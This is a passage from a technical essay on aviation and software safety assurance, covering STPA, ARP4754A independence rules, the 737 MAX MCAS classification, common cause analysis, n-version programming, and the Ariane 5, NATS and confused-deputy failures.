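combinations to consider. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a simple control structure and adding detail only later, and they say STPA has turned out much cheaper than traditional methods. The independent studies do not confirm this. Sulaman and colleagues found little difference in time, and Nanda and colleagues found that STPA required the most modelling. An early analysis may still save money if it prevents a redesign, but neither study measured that.

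The results also depend on the analysts. Leveson and Thomas claim that their four types are provably complete, meaning that no command can be unsafe in any other way. Even if this is true, analysts can still miss contexts or causes. "Too late during the landing roll" covers the Warsaw accident, but an analyst still has to think of a flooded runway to discover why the command might be late. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a team from several disciplines, led by a facilitator who usually needs years of experience with large STPA projects. They also report that different practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the Rolls-Royce system. If this holds for other systems, trained teams may be fairly reliable, but few companies will have such an experienced facilitator at first.

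It can also be hard to know when to stop, since every cause has causes of its own. Sulaman and colleagues describe a rule from earlier work by Fleming's team that lets analysts stop refining a cause once they have found an effective way to prevent or control it. This saves effort, but analysts have to judge correctly what is effective. At Warsaw, an analyst who wrote "wheel speed sensor fails" and added a second sensor might have stopped there, without considering the flooded runway that defeats both sensors. The rule also does not tell analysts when they have considered enough contexts.

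Finally, STPA does not produce probabilities, while certification can require evidence that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Leveson and Thomas reply that such figures assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail at random. The Warsaw logic would have delayed the reversers every time it met the same conditions. But those conditions have a frequency, even if the software has no meaningful failure rate. For a given landing,

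$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{context}) \times P(\text{unsafe action} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{both}).$$

For a flawed rule, the middle term is 1, and engineers can estimate the first term from weather records and landing data. They cannot estimate it for a context that nobody has thought of, so they have to search for unsafe contexts before calculating. Nanda and colleagues similarly combine the methods, using STPA to find unsafe commands and fault trees to calculate the probability of component failures. In a containment claim, a low failure rate for the assured core's hardware therefore does not address an unsafe control action that the core's software will perform whenever the context arises.

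## Testing independence claims that lower assurance levels

A partition lets engineers grade a component by the harm it can do alone. Civil aviation also allows a lower development assurance level when a component can cause the hazard only if a second, independent component goes wrong too. Neither component then has to be as trustworthy as one that could cause the hazard alone, provided that a single mistake is unlikely to make both go wrong.

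Manufacturers take the rules for lowering assurance levels from SAE International's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010). The 1996 edition already let them reduce levels if a safety analysis showed that the architecture kept errors contained. Steve Beland, a Boeing engineer, explained the planned revision to an FAA conference. In *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), he admits that manufacturers had not always based levels on rigorous analysis or properly defined the boundaries of containment. The published standard kept the options in his draft but changed some terms.

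### How components can share the burden

Engineers start with a failure condition, such as a thrust reverser opening in flight, and look for its functional failure sets. A functional failure set is a component or group of components whose incorrect behaviour leads to the failure condition. It resembles a minimal cut set in a fault tree but covers development errors as well as random failures.

The standard recognises two kinds of independence between the members of a set:

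- **Functional independence** means that the members have different functions and requirements, so a wrong or misread requirement is unlikely to affect both.
- **Item development independence** means that the hardware or software items have different designs, so a design error, or a fault in a programming language or tool, is unlikely to affect both.

Each member also gets two grades. The function level governs the work of deciding what the function must do, and the item level governs the work of building the hardware and software that do it. With both kinds of independence, engineers can choose between two options:

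| Failure condition | No independence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others no lower than C | Two members at B, any others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others no lower than D | Two members at C, any others no lower than D |
| Major | C | One member at C | Two members at D |

Each member must meet at least the level that its own worst effect requires. For a catastrophic condition, engineers must also carry out the overall integration at Level A, whichever option they choose.

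Even if two Bs can replace an A and two Cs can replace a B, engineers can't replace an A with four Cs, a substitution that Beland's slides jokingly call "DALgebra". The rules keep engineers in the same row of the table however many times they divide a function.

### A thrust reverser with a lock

Suppose an aircraft has two functions that affect its thrust reverser. The control function opens the reverser when the pilots select reverse thrust, but should ignore that selection in flight. The lock function holds the reverser shut until the aircraft is on the ground. It would be catastrophic for the reverser to open in flight, which can happen only if both functions go wrong, so they form a functional failure set with two members. Suppose also that if only one function goes wrong, it can cause no more than major harm.

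If engineers can show both kinds of independence, they may assign the lock level A and the control function level C, or assign both level B. But suppose a reviewer finds that both functions take their definition of "on the ground" from the same paragraph of the aircraft's specification. If that definition is wrong, the control function may accept a mistaken command in flight just as the lock releases. Separate teams and processors would not prevent this, because both teams would implement the same wrong definition. With this shared definition, the engineers can claim only item development independence.

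| What engineers can show | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of independence | Lock: function A, items A. Control: function C, items C | Both: function B, items B |
| Item development independence only | Lock: function A, items A. Control: function A, items C | Both: function A, items B |
| Functional independence only | Functions A and C, shared items A | Functions B and B, shared items A |
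| Neither | Everything at A | Everything at A |

Without functional independence, the requirements therefore no longer qualify for a lower assurance level, but the software still does. Under option 1, the control function's requirements rise from level C to level A, while its software stays at C. Under option 2, both sets of requirements rise from B to A, while the software for both stays at B.

The functional independence row covers only two different functions running on the same computer. Anything they share must meet Level A. Beland adds that engineers should check whether the partitioning preserves functional independence and revise the function levels if it does not. Partitioning can keep two well-separated functions from interfering with each other, but it cannot make their requirements independent.

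The function and software grades can also combine unsafely. Engineers might assign Level A to the lock's function and Level C to its software, but Level C to the control function and Level A to its software. Each member would have one Level A grade, yet a requirements error in the control function and a coding error in the lock could together open the reverser, and both errors would come from Level C work. Beland tells engineers to look for such combinations and reassign the levels.

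He also points out that two Level B components do not easily make a Level A function, and he denies that the rules endorse n-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. That approach left the same flawed filter in both channels of the Qantas A330's computers.

### The equivalent rule for cars

Under ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each of which must satisfy the original by itself. They can divide an ASIL D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. QM (quality management) means that the standard's safety measures do not apply to that element.

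Lower assurance levels are allowed only if the two elements meet the standard's requirement for independence, which is stricter than freedom from interference. Engineers have to show this by analysing how the two could fail together. Two copies of the same software do not qualify unless the analysis shows that they are independent despite containing the same code.

When engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two elements, they label an element at ASIL B "B(D)" to record where its requirement came from. They still integrate the two elements to ASIL D, which resembles the aviation rule that integration stays at Level A.

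Aviation allows no member of a catastrophic set to fall below level C, whereas ISO 26262 allows a split into ASIL D and QM, which makes one element responsible for the whole requirement. ISO 26262 also permits repeated decomposition, so B(D) can become A(D) and A(D). Four ASIL A elements could in principle share an ASIL D requirement, a kind of result that aviation's row rule prevents. Each further split needs its own argument for independence, so the claim becomes harder to support as the grades fall.

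### What a reviewer has to see

The reviewer should first look for a separate set of requirements for each member, traced to its source. Two documents with different authors still count as one source if both copy a definition from the same place. For the reverser, the reviewer should find the sentence that defines "on the ground" for each function and ask what would happen if it were wrong.

The reviewer should then trace each member's data back to the sensor that produced them, including any converter or shared calculation. If the lock and the control function both use the same weight-on-wheels signal, one bad signal can make both respond wrongly. In Toyota's Camry, both pedal sensors shared a converter, which was the weak point.

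Assumptions about people and the environment are easier to miss, because they may not appear in either design. Both reverser functions might rely on pilots never selecting reverse thrust in the air, or on the wheels always spinning up quickly after touchdown. If both rely on quick wheel spin-up, they could fail together on a flooded runway even if they have different code, sensors and suppliers. When a safeguard depends on the crew, analysts also need to check whether the fault it guards against would distract or mislead the crew.

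Beland's draft requires manufacturers to describe how the members interact and to support the claimed independence. Manufacturers must also record their assumptions and turn them into requirements. After assigning assurance levels to items, engineers must check that the chosen items have not introduced a common weakness that undermines the functional independence. For example, two functions with unrelated requirements may use the same commercial network switch.

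Later modifications can invalidate an independence claim. SAE replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B in December 2023, and manufacturers now have to assign a formal change category to every modification. The core principles carry over, according to *ARP4754B Explained*, a page by Jama Software, which sells requirements tools. The company's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* reports that the companion standard, ARP4761A, has a new appendix on assigning assurance levels and adds an analysis of cascading effects. The FAA has not yet revised the circular that recognises ARP4754A, and its European counterpart has not adopted ARP4754B as a formal means of compliance, so a reviewer should check which edition applies to a given aircraft.

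### The case for the rules, and its weak point

The main argument for lowering levels is that assurance takes money and skilled people's time. If every part of a redundant system needed Level A work, manufacturers would have less reason to add a second safeguard. Beland presents the rules as a way to focus effort where it matters most. Airbus, in a consultation comment that EASA published, agreed that manufacturers can take credit for a system's architecture and argued that assigning levels is not a safety objective in itself. That seems right, since the aim is to prevent the accident, and a good second barrier may do more to prevent it than another round of reviews on the first.

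Aviation's safety record also counts in favour of its methods. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. These figures make it hard to argue that the system as a whole is careless. They are weak evidence for the assurance-level rules, because training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to the record, and many of the aircraft it covers predate ARP4754A.

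The critics' best point is that engineers judge the independence of requirements and do not measure it. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the events that each member contains an error that matters. Then

$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = P(E_1) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1).$$

If two components each have a 1 in 100 chance of an error and the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If half of the first component's errors come from a requirement that the second shares, the chance of both is at least 1 in 200. These numbers are invented, but the difference comes entirely from how likely the second component is to have an error when the first does, which testing either component alone doesn't reveal.

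Real assurance levels do not have probabilities attached, and Beland lists linking the two among the mistakes that the revision was meant to correct. Nobody can therefore calculate how much independence makes up for a drop from level A to level B. The reduction that the table allows for independence is a convention that experts agreed on, and Beland describes their agreement as a "delicate consensus".

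Tools can check part of an independence claim. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues modelled a published teaching example for ARP4754A. In the example, engineers replace two brake control units with one two-channel unit because it is cheaper and easier to maintain. They then discover that the design violates a safety requirement that its operating modes be mutually exclusive, and change the hydraulics. Automated analysis of the model showed that the flaw affected more of the designs than the example reported, and that engineers could have detected it before switching to one unit.

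This kind of analysis can find combinations of failures that a manual review misses, but it would not detect that two functions rely on the same incorrect definition of when an aircraft is on the ground.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these rules start from the severity of the failure condition. If that severity is wrong, engineers use the wrong row of the table and may never have to show independence. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case.

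The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. If the pilots used their trim switches to move the stabilizer back and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

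Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On each flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading.

#### How Boeing classified the hazard

Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation in the normal flight envelope as "major", two steps below catastrophic, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators at the NTSB. This classification applied even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could.

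That classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls without unusual skill or strength, and immediately trim away the extra force on the control column. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing used the same assumptions on its other models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

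JATR describes the timing behind the assumption. FAA guidance for test pilots often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees},$$

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. JATR found no studies to support the guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer times, even for events that the pilots expected.

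Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it in 2016 from high speeds to low speeds. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the Lion Air investigators' finding that the limit on stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, well beyond the figure in the original safety assessment. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer takes about nine seconds to reach the new limit. The flight recorders show that the first movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one, so neither crew stopped it within the four seconds the design allowed.

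Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept its classification. But the written safety assessment covered the software requirements only through revision C. Revision D added the low speeds, and the certified aircraft used revision E.

MCAS also had a "hazardous" failure condition, with a maximum probability of $10^{-7}$. The assessment multiplied the chance of the system failing by a $10^{-3}$ chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as $10^{-4}$. JATR considered this a misuse of the $10^{-3}$ figure, which is meant to help choose flight tests.

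#### One sensor, several effects

The simulator tests moved the stabilizer directly, as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column forces increase and saw the nose drop.

The pilots on the accident flights had far more to deal with. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian aircraft the difference reached 59 degrees. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the safety assessment covered how this combination of warnings and MCAS activation would affect the pilots' response.

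The crew were therefore a poor second barrier against this fault. If pilots handle a runaway stabilizer correctly 99 times in 100 when nothing else is wrong, that rate is weak evidence of how they perform when the cause of the runaway is also setting off other warnings. The assumption did hold on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and completed the flight.

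#### What the reviews found

JATR found that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing spread the analysis over several documents and reused parts of it from the earlier 737 without re-examining them enough. Its study of multiple failures considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one is lost and the other gives a false reading. Because that case was already catastrophic, Boeing did not update the study when it added MCAS, so it missed what a single false reading could now do.

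Boeing also treated several false activations as no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. Indonesian investigators concluded in their final report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, that the assumptions about the crew were incorrect and inconsistent with the "major" classification.

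JATR found many places where Boeing's work fell short of ARP4754A's objectives. But the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reports that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, and that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA completed its own first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

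#### A classification error

The NTSB and JATR trace the "major" rating on the MAX to assumptions about how pilots would respond, not to an argument that two independent functions would both have to fail. This was a classification error rather than a false claim of independence, so the MAX is not evidence that the options in ARP4754A's table are unsafe.

Engineers can avoid having to prove independence if they count on pilots to help manage a failure. A functional failure set contains functions and items, and engineers must support any claim that these are independent. Pilots are neither, so engineers credit their help earlier, when deciding how severe the failure is. A major failure condition can rest on a single member at Level C, with no independence to prove. If Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition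 would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. JATR notes that MCAS did not compare sensors or limit its own authority enough to match the hazard.

A reviewer should therefore test a hazard's severity before testing the independence claim. JATR recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard whose key mitigation is crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. For MCAS, this would have meant working out what happens if the pilots do nothing for ten seconds, or if they restore only part of the trim after each activation.

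## Looking for causes that isolated components share

Two perfectly partitioned components can still fail at the same time if a single event, error or input, known as a common cause, affects both. Aviation's established method for finding such causes is common cause analysis. It is also the conventional answer to Leveson's objection that engineers study components one at a time, because it looks for links between parts that the design treats as separate.

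### Three searches for shared causes

ARP4761 divides the search for shared causes into three analyses. *ARP4761A Introduction*, a page by the training company AFuzion, describes the aim of each. The findings in the last column are invented examples.

| Analysis | Question | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Is the equipment in each zone of the aircraft installed safely, without interference between systems or traps for mechanics? | The wires of both brake computers pass through one bracket |
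| Particular risks analysis | What would one outside event, such as a fire, a fluid leak, a bird strike or lightning, do to everything it reaches? | Pieces of a burst tyre could cut two hydraulic lines |
| Common mode analysis | Are the failures that engineers counted as independent really independent? | Both brake computers run the same program |

Zonal analysis is necessary because system diagrams do not show where the parts are. Drawing on experience at the aircraft maker Saab, Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) write in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* that analyses based on schematics do not cover the physical installation well enough, especially when space is tight.

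The first two analyses show that two programs on one computer occupy the same zone, depend on the same power supply and would burn in the same fire. Partitioning does not replace the physical distance between separate boxes, so if losing both programs would be catastrophic, at least one of them needs a backup on another computer in another place.

Common mode analysis starts from the safety assessment, which lists every assumption of independence made in analyzing hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions. Engineers adapt a general questionnaire about shared causes to their project and use it to check each assumption. The questions cover errors in requirements, design, manufacturing, installation and maintenance, as well as failed parts. For each assumption, the engineers record what a shared cause would do and what would limit the harm.

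### The 2023 guidance and the 2024 rule

In December 2023, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* replaced the original ARP4761 and added cascading effects analysis, which traces the consequences of an initial failure from system to system. A common cause affects two components directly, whereas in a cascade the failure of one component causes the other to fail. If an electrical supply fails, for example, analysts list the computers that lose power, the functions that relied on them, and the effects the crew would face. On the Boeing 787 with the battery fire, this analysis could have led from the power shutdown to the ventilation computer and the smoke in the cabin. Because it starts from a failure, it is less likely to find an accident like the loss of Mars Polar Lander, where every part did what its specification required.

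The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force for large aircraft since September 2024, makes it a US regulatory requirement that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. European rules already required this, but the FAA had left it to guidance. The new rule also restricts designs in which two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could be latent, meaning it could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

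Latent failures matter for any design with a monitor. Suppose a monitor fails at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour and mechanics test it every $T = 1{,}000$ hours. On average, it is dead for a fraction of the time equal to

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{10^{-5}\times 1{,}000}{2} = 0.005.$$

On 1 flight in 200, then, the function it watches is flying without a monitor, and one more failure is enough.

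Neither document says much about design errors. Specialists from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities wrote the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, which notes that existing guidance is not explicit about what a single development error may lead to. Manufacturers and regulators had argued over whether careful development was enough, or whether the design also had to withstand an error that went undetected. The team answers that both are necessary.

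Engineers cannot prevent every fragment of a burst engine from reaching another engine, so regulators accept a design that reduces the exposure as far as is practical. The team applies the same standard to shared design errors and expects manufacturers to state and justify any exposure that remains. It admits that the judgement is "inherently subjective".

### The beta factor

For hardware, engineers can put a number on shared failures. In the beta-factor model, each of two channels fails on a demand with probability $Q$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures strikes both channels at once. The probability that both fail is then

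$$P(\text{both}) = [(1-\beta)Q]^2 + \beta Q.$$

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers the shared ones. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and all failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in a million. If 5 per cent of the failures are shared,

$$P(\text{both}) = (0.95\times10^{-3})^2 + 0.05\times10^{-3} \approx 5.1\times10^{-5},$$

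which is about 50 times worse. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the second term, so the usual ways of improving a redundant system do much less than expected:

| Design | All channels fail, no shared failures | All channels fail, 5 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing on 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 per million | 51 per million |
| Three such channels | 0.001 per million | 50 per million |
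| Two channels, each failing on 1 demand in 10,000 | 0.01 per million | 5 per million |

Adding a third channel barely reduces the risk if the shared failures disable it too. Halving $\beta$ would nearly halve the risk, and engineers can do that by using separate rooms, different suppliers or staggered maintenance.

Software design errors fit this model badly. Hardware wears out at different times in different units, but a design error is present in every copy of a program from the start and causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. $\beta$ is 1 if two identical programs receive that input together, but it may be close to 0 if they process different data. The fraction therefore depends as much on the programs' inputs as on the programs themselves, and past failures are a poor guide to it because engineers correct the errors they find. The Certification Management Team allows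 manufacturers to add development errors to a fault tree, but only qualitatively, without probabilities.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

One remedy is n-version programming, which gives the channels different programs and uses a voter to compare the results. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Chen and Avizienis proposed it as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. Its ideal benefit, according to the paper, depends entirely on the versions failing independently, and Eckhardt and Lee showed why nobody can assume that they will.

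Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both of their programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs the system will receive gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

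The first term is the value under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that a tenth of teams get them wrong, and that every team handles the rest correctly. The average program fails on $0.01\times0.1 = 0.001$ of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs fail together once in a million. The real figure is

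$$0.01\times0.1^2 = 10^{-4},$$

or 100 in a million. Once the first program has failed, the input must have been a hard one, and the second program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on it too. The teams did not copy from each other. They had the same difficult problem.

The result assumes that both teams come from the same pool. If engineers deliberately use two different methods, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the variance is replaced by the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, which can be negative. In the example, if method A's hard inputs were all easy for method B and vice versa, the two programs would never fail together. This is a good reason to prefer functional independence to a second version of the same program.

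### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

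Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced fewer than 130 tests on which at least two failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

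Supporters of n-version programming objected that students had worked under looser rules than the method prescribes, and that light acceptance testing had left in faults a professional project would have removed. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately and that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The objection about testing is partly right, since more testing would have changed the numbers, but it doesn't show that failures would be independent, because the faults that survive heavier testing may well be those on the hardest inputs.

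A second version was still useful in the experiment. The published counts imply that an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 tests in a million, which is more than 30 times the 0.4 or so expected if failures were independent, but less than a fiftieth of the average single version's failure rate. Hatton later made the same general point, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, that versions can give a useful gain even if they do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", so the experiment does not give engineers a factor they can apply elsewhere.

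Measuring the gain for a critical system is impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. A joint failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of running, so no practical test could run long enough to measure it.

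Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, which has revived the question of whether versions fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets out to measure whether programs written by twelve models fail on the same inputs, using 224 problems in five programming languages. Eckhardt and Lee's argument gives no reason to expect these programs to fail independently either, because they face the same hard inputs.

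### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement. One was active and the other ran as a backup, with identical hardware and software. Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

1. A routine that aligned the system before launch kept running after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this, but Ariane 5 did not.
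2. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number did not fit.
3. The backup treated the error as a fault in itself and shut down. The active system did the same 72 milliseconds later.
4. The active system sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

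The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or far below the maximum, and because they wanted to keep the processor's load under 80 per cent. Their reasoning held for Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the system with Ariane 5's trajectory, which was missing from the system's requirements.

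The shutdown in the third step was a deliberate design choice, which the board attributes to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Stopping a unit and leaving the work to its twin is sensible if a chip breaks, but it doesn't help if the software cannot handle the flight, because the twin runs the same software.

### The flight plan that stopped two computers

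On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that controls the UK's air traffic, lost its automatic processing of flight plans. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains how one valid flight plan caused the failure.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and a European system had added extra waypoints to it, as usual. The software at NATS had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, but it rejected the first two candidates for the exit because they were added waypoints that did not appear in the airline's original plan. The third candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its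 entry.

The primary system stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and stopped too. Both were down within about 20 seconds. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

Restarting didn't help at first, because the plan stayed at the head of the queue and went back to the computers each time they reconnected. NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, only after more than four hours, and automatic processing resumed nearly six hours after the failure. Until then, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. There were no safety incidents.

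In its own investigation, NATS stresses how unlikely the event was. It required a plan with six particular attributes, and the system had handled over 15 million plans since 2018 without receiving one that had all six. NATS had described the correct logic in a guide, but the supplier missed it when writing the code, and nobody could test every combination.

The record of 15 million plans is weaker evidence than it sounds. Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 software would have set this plan aside for manual handling and kept running, because it had a separate check that NATS did not know about. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, so the plans that the first version processed are little evidence of how reliable the failed version was.

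### Would common mode analysis have found them?

In a common mode analysis, an analyst checks early on whether redundant units share their software. They did in both systems, so the next step would be to work out what happens if an input makes that software stop. An analyst could have done this without knowing which input would stop it. Done well, the analysis would almost certainly have found the weakness in each design, but probably not the trigger. Finding the triggers required comparing an old number format with the horizontal velocity of a new trajectory in one case, and thinking of two places with the same code on either side of the UK, one of them in North Dakota, in the other.

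The engineers already knew that their units were identical, however, so finding the weakness would not have been enough. They had accepted it because they saw the backup as protection against broken hardware, which NATS and Frequentis Comsoft still described as its main purpose after the failure. An analysis could have helped only by making someone justify using identical units.

The Certification Management Team's method improves on a questionnaire by requiring engineers to write down, for each shared weakness, which errors the design tolerates and which it does not. For example, using different compilers for two channels protects against errors in a compiler but not errors in the source code or the requirements. For Ariane 5, engineers would have had to write that the backup covered only hardware faults and that a software fault in both units would destroy the rocket, which would have been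 hard to approve.

The flight plan system might have passed under the team's method, which applies to catastrophic conditions on large aircraft. Losing automatic flight plans is not catastrophic if staff can restrict traffic safely, as they did. The CAA had not audited changes to the system, largely because it expected them to have little effect on safety. It was right, but a search that covers only safety will miss shared causes whose main effect is disruption.

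The choice of remedy also depends on where the error came from:

| Remedy | Ariane 5 | UK flight plans |
|---|---|---|
| A second program from the same specification | Uncertain: the specification lacked the new trajectory, but another team might have protected the conversion | Would probably have helped: the guide described the right logic, and another team might have coded it |
| Carrying on without the bad value or plan | Would have helped: the alignment routine had no use in flight | Would have helped: one flight would have needed manual handling |

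The 2018 flight plan software would, by chance, have been a good backup for the 2021 version on that day, but it could not have been used in practice because the software had been rewritten to handle a change in the UK's airspace.

NATS told the panel that it uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that elsewhere the main obstacle was the cost of developing and assuring a second program. It also defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were bad, and that dropping a message might corrupt later updates to the same flight. These difficulties are real, but they do not justify giving the backup the same plan that had just stopped the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this, and the CAA panel concluded that the system should have been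 able to quarantine such a plan.

The panel asked NATS to review which of its systems have diverse software. CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) marks that review as complete but does not list the systems. A reviewer of any redundant design can check more narrowly whether an input that stops the primary goes to the backup next. This check does not require a second program.

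## Checking on whose authority a privileged component acts

A partition can stop a maintenance program from commanding an aircraft's actuators directly, but the program may still be able to send a request to a component that has permission to command them. The management partitions that Rushby recommends for shared devices work this way. If such a partition carries out every well-formed request, the maintenance program can do anything the management partition can.

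In computer security, a deputy is a privileged component that acts for others. It becomes a confused deputy when a requester leads it to use its own authority for something the requester has no authority to do. To check for this, a reviewer lists the actions each privileged component takes on request and records who chooses the target of each action and whose permission allows the action.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

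Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Hardy's team made the compiler record which language features people used in a file there called STAT.
2. To let the compiler write to STAT, the team gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in SYSX.
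3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of BILL, the billing file, which was also in SYSX.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system found that the compiler had its license and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

A partition around the compiler would have made no difference in this story, because no program altered another program's memory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission before opening the file.

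The compiler wrote two kinds of output, and each should have depended on a different permission:

| Output | Who names the file | Permission that should decide | Permission that did decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics | The compiler's developers | The compiler's | The compiler's |
| Debugging output | The user | The user's | Either the user's or the compiler's |

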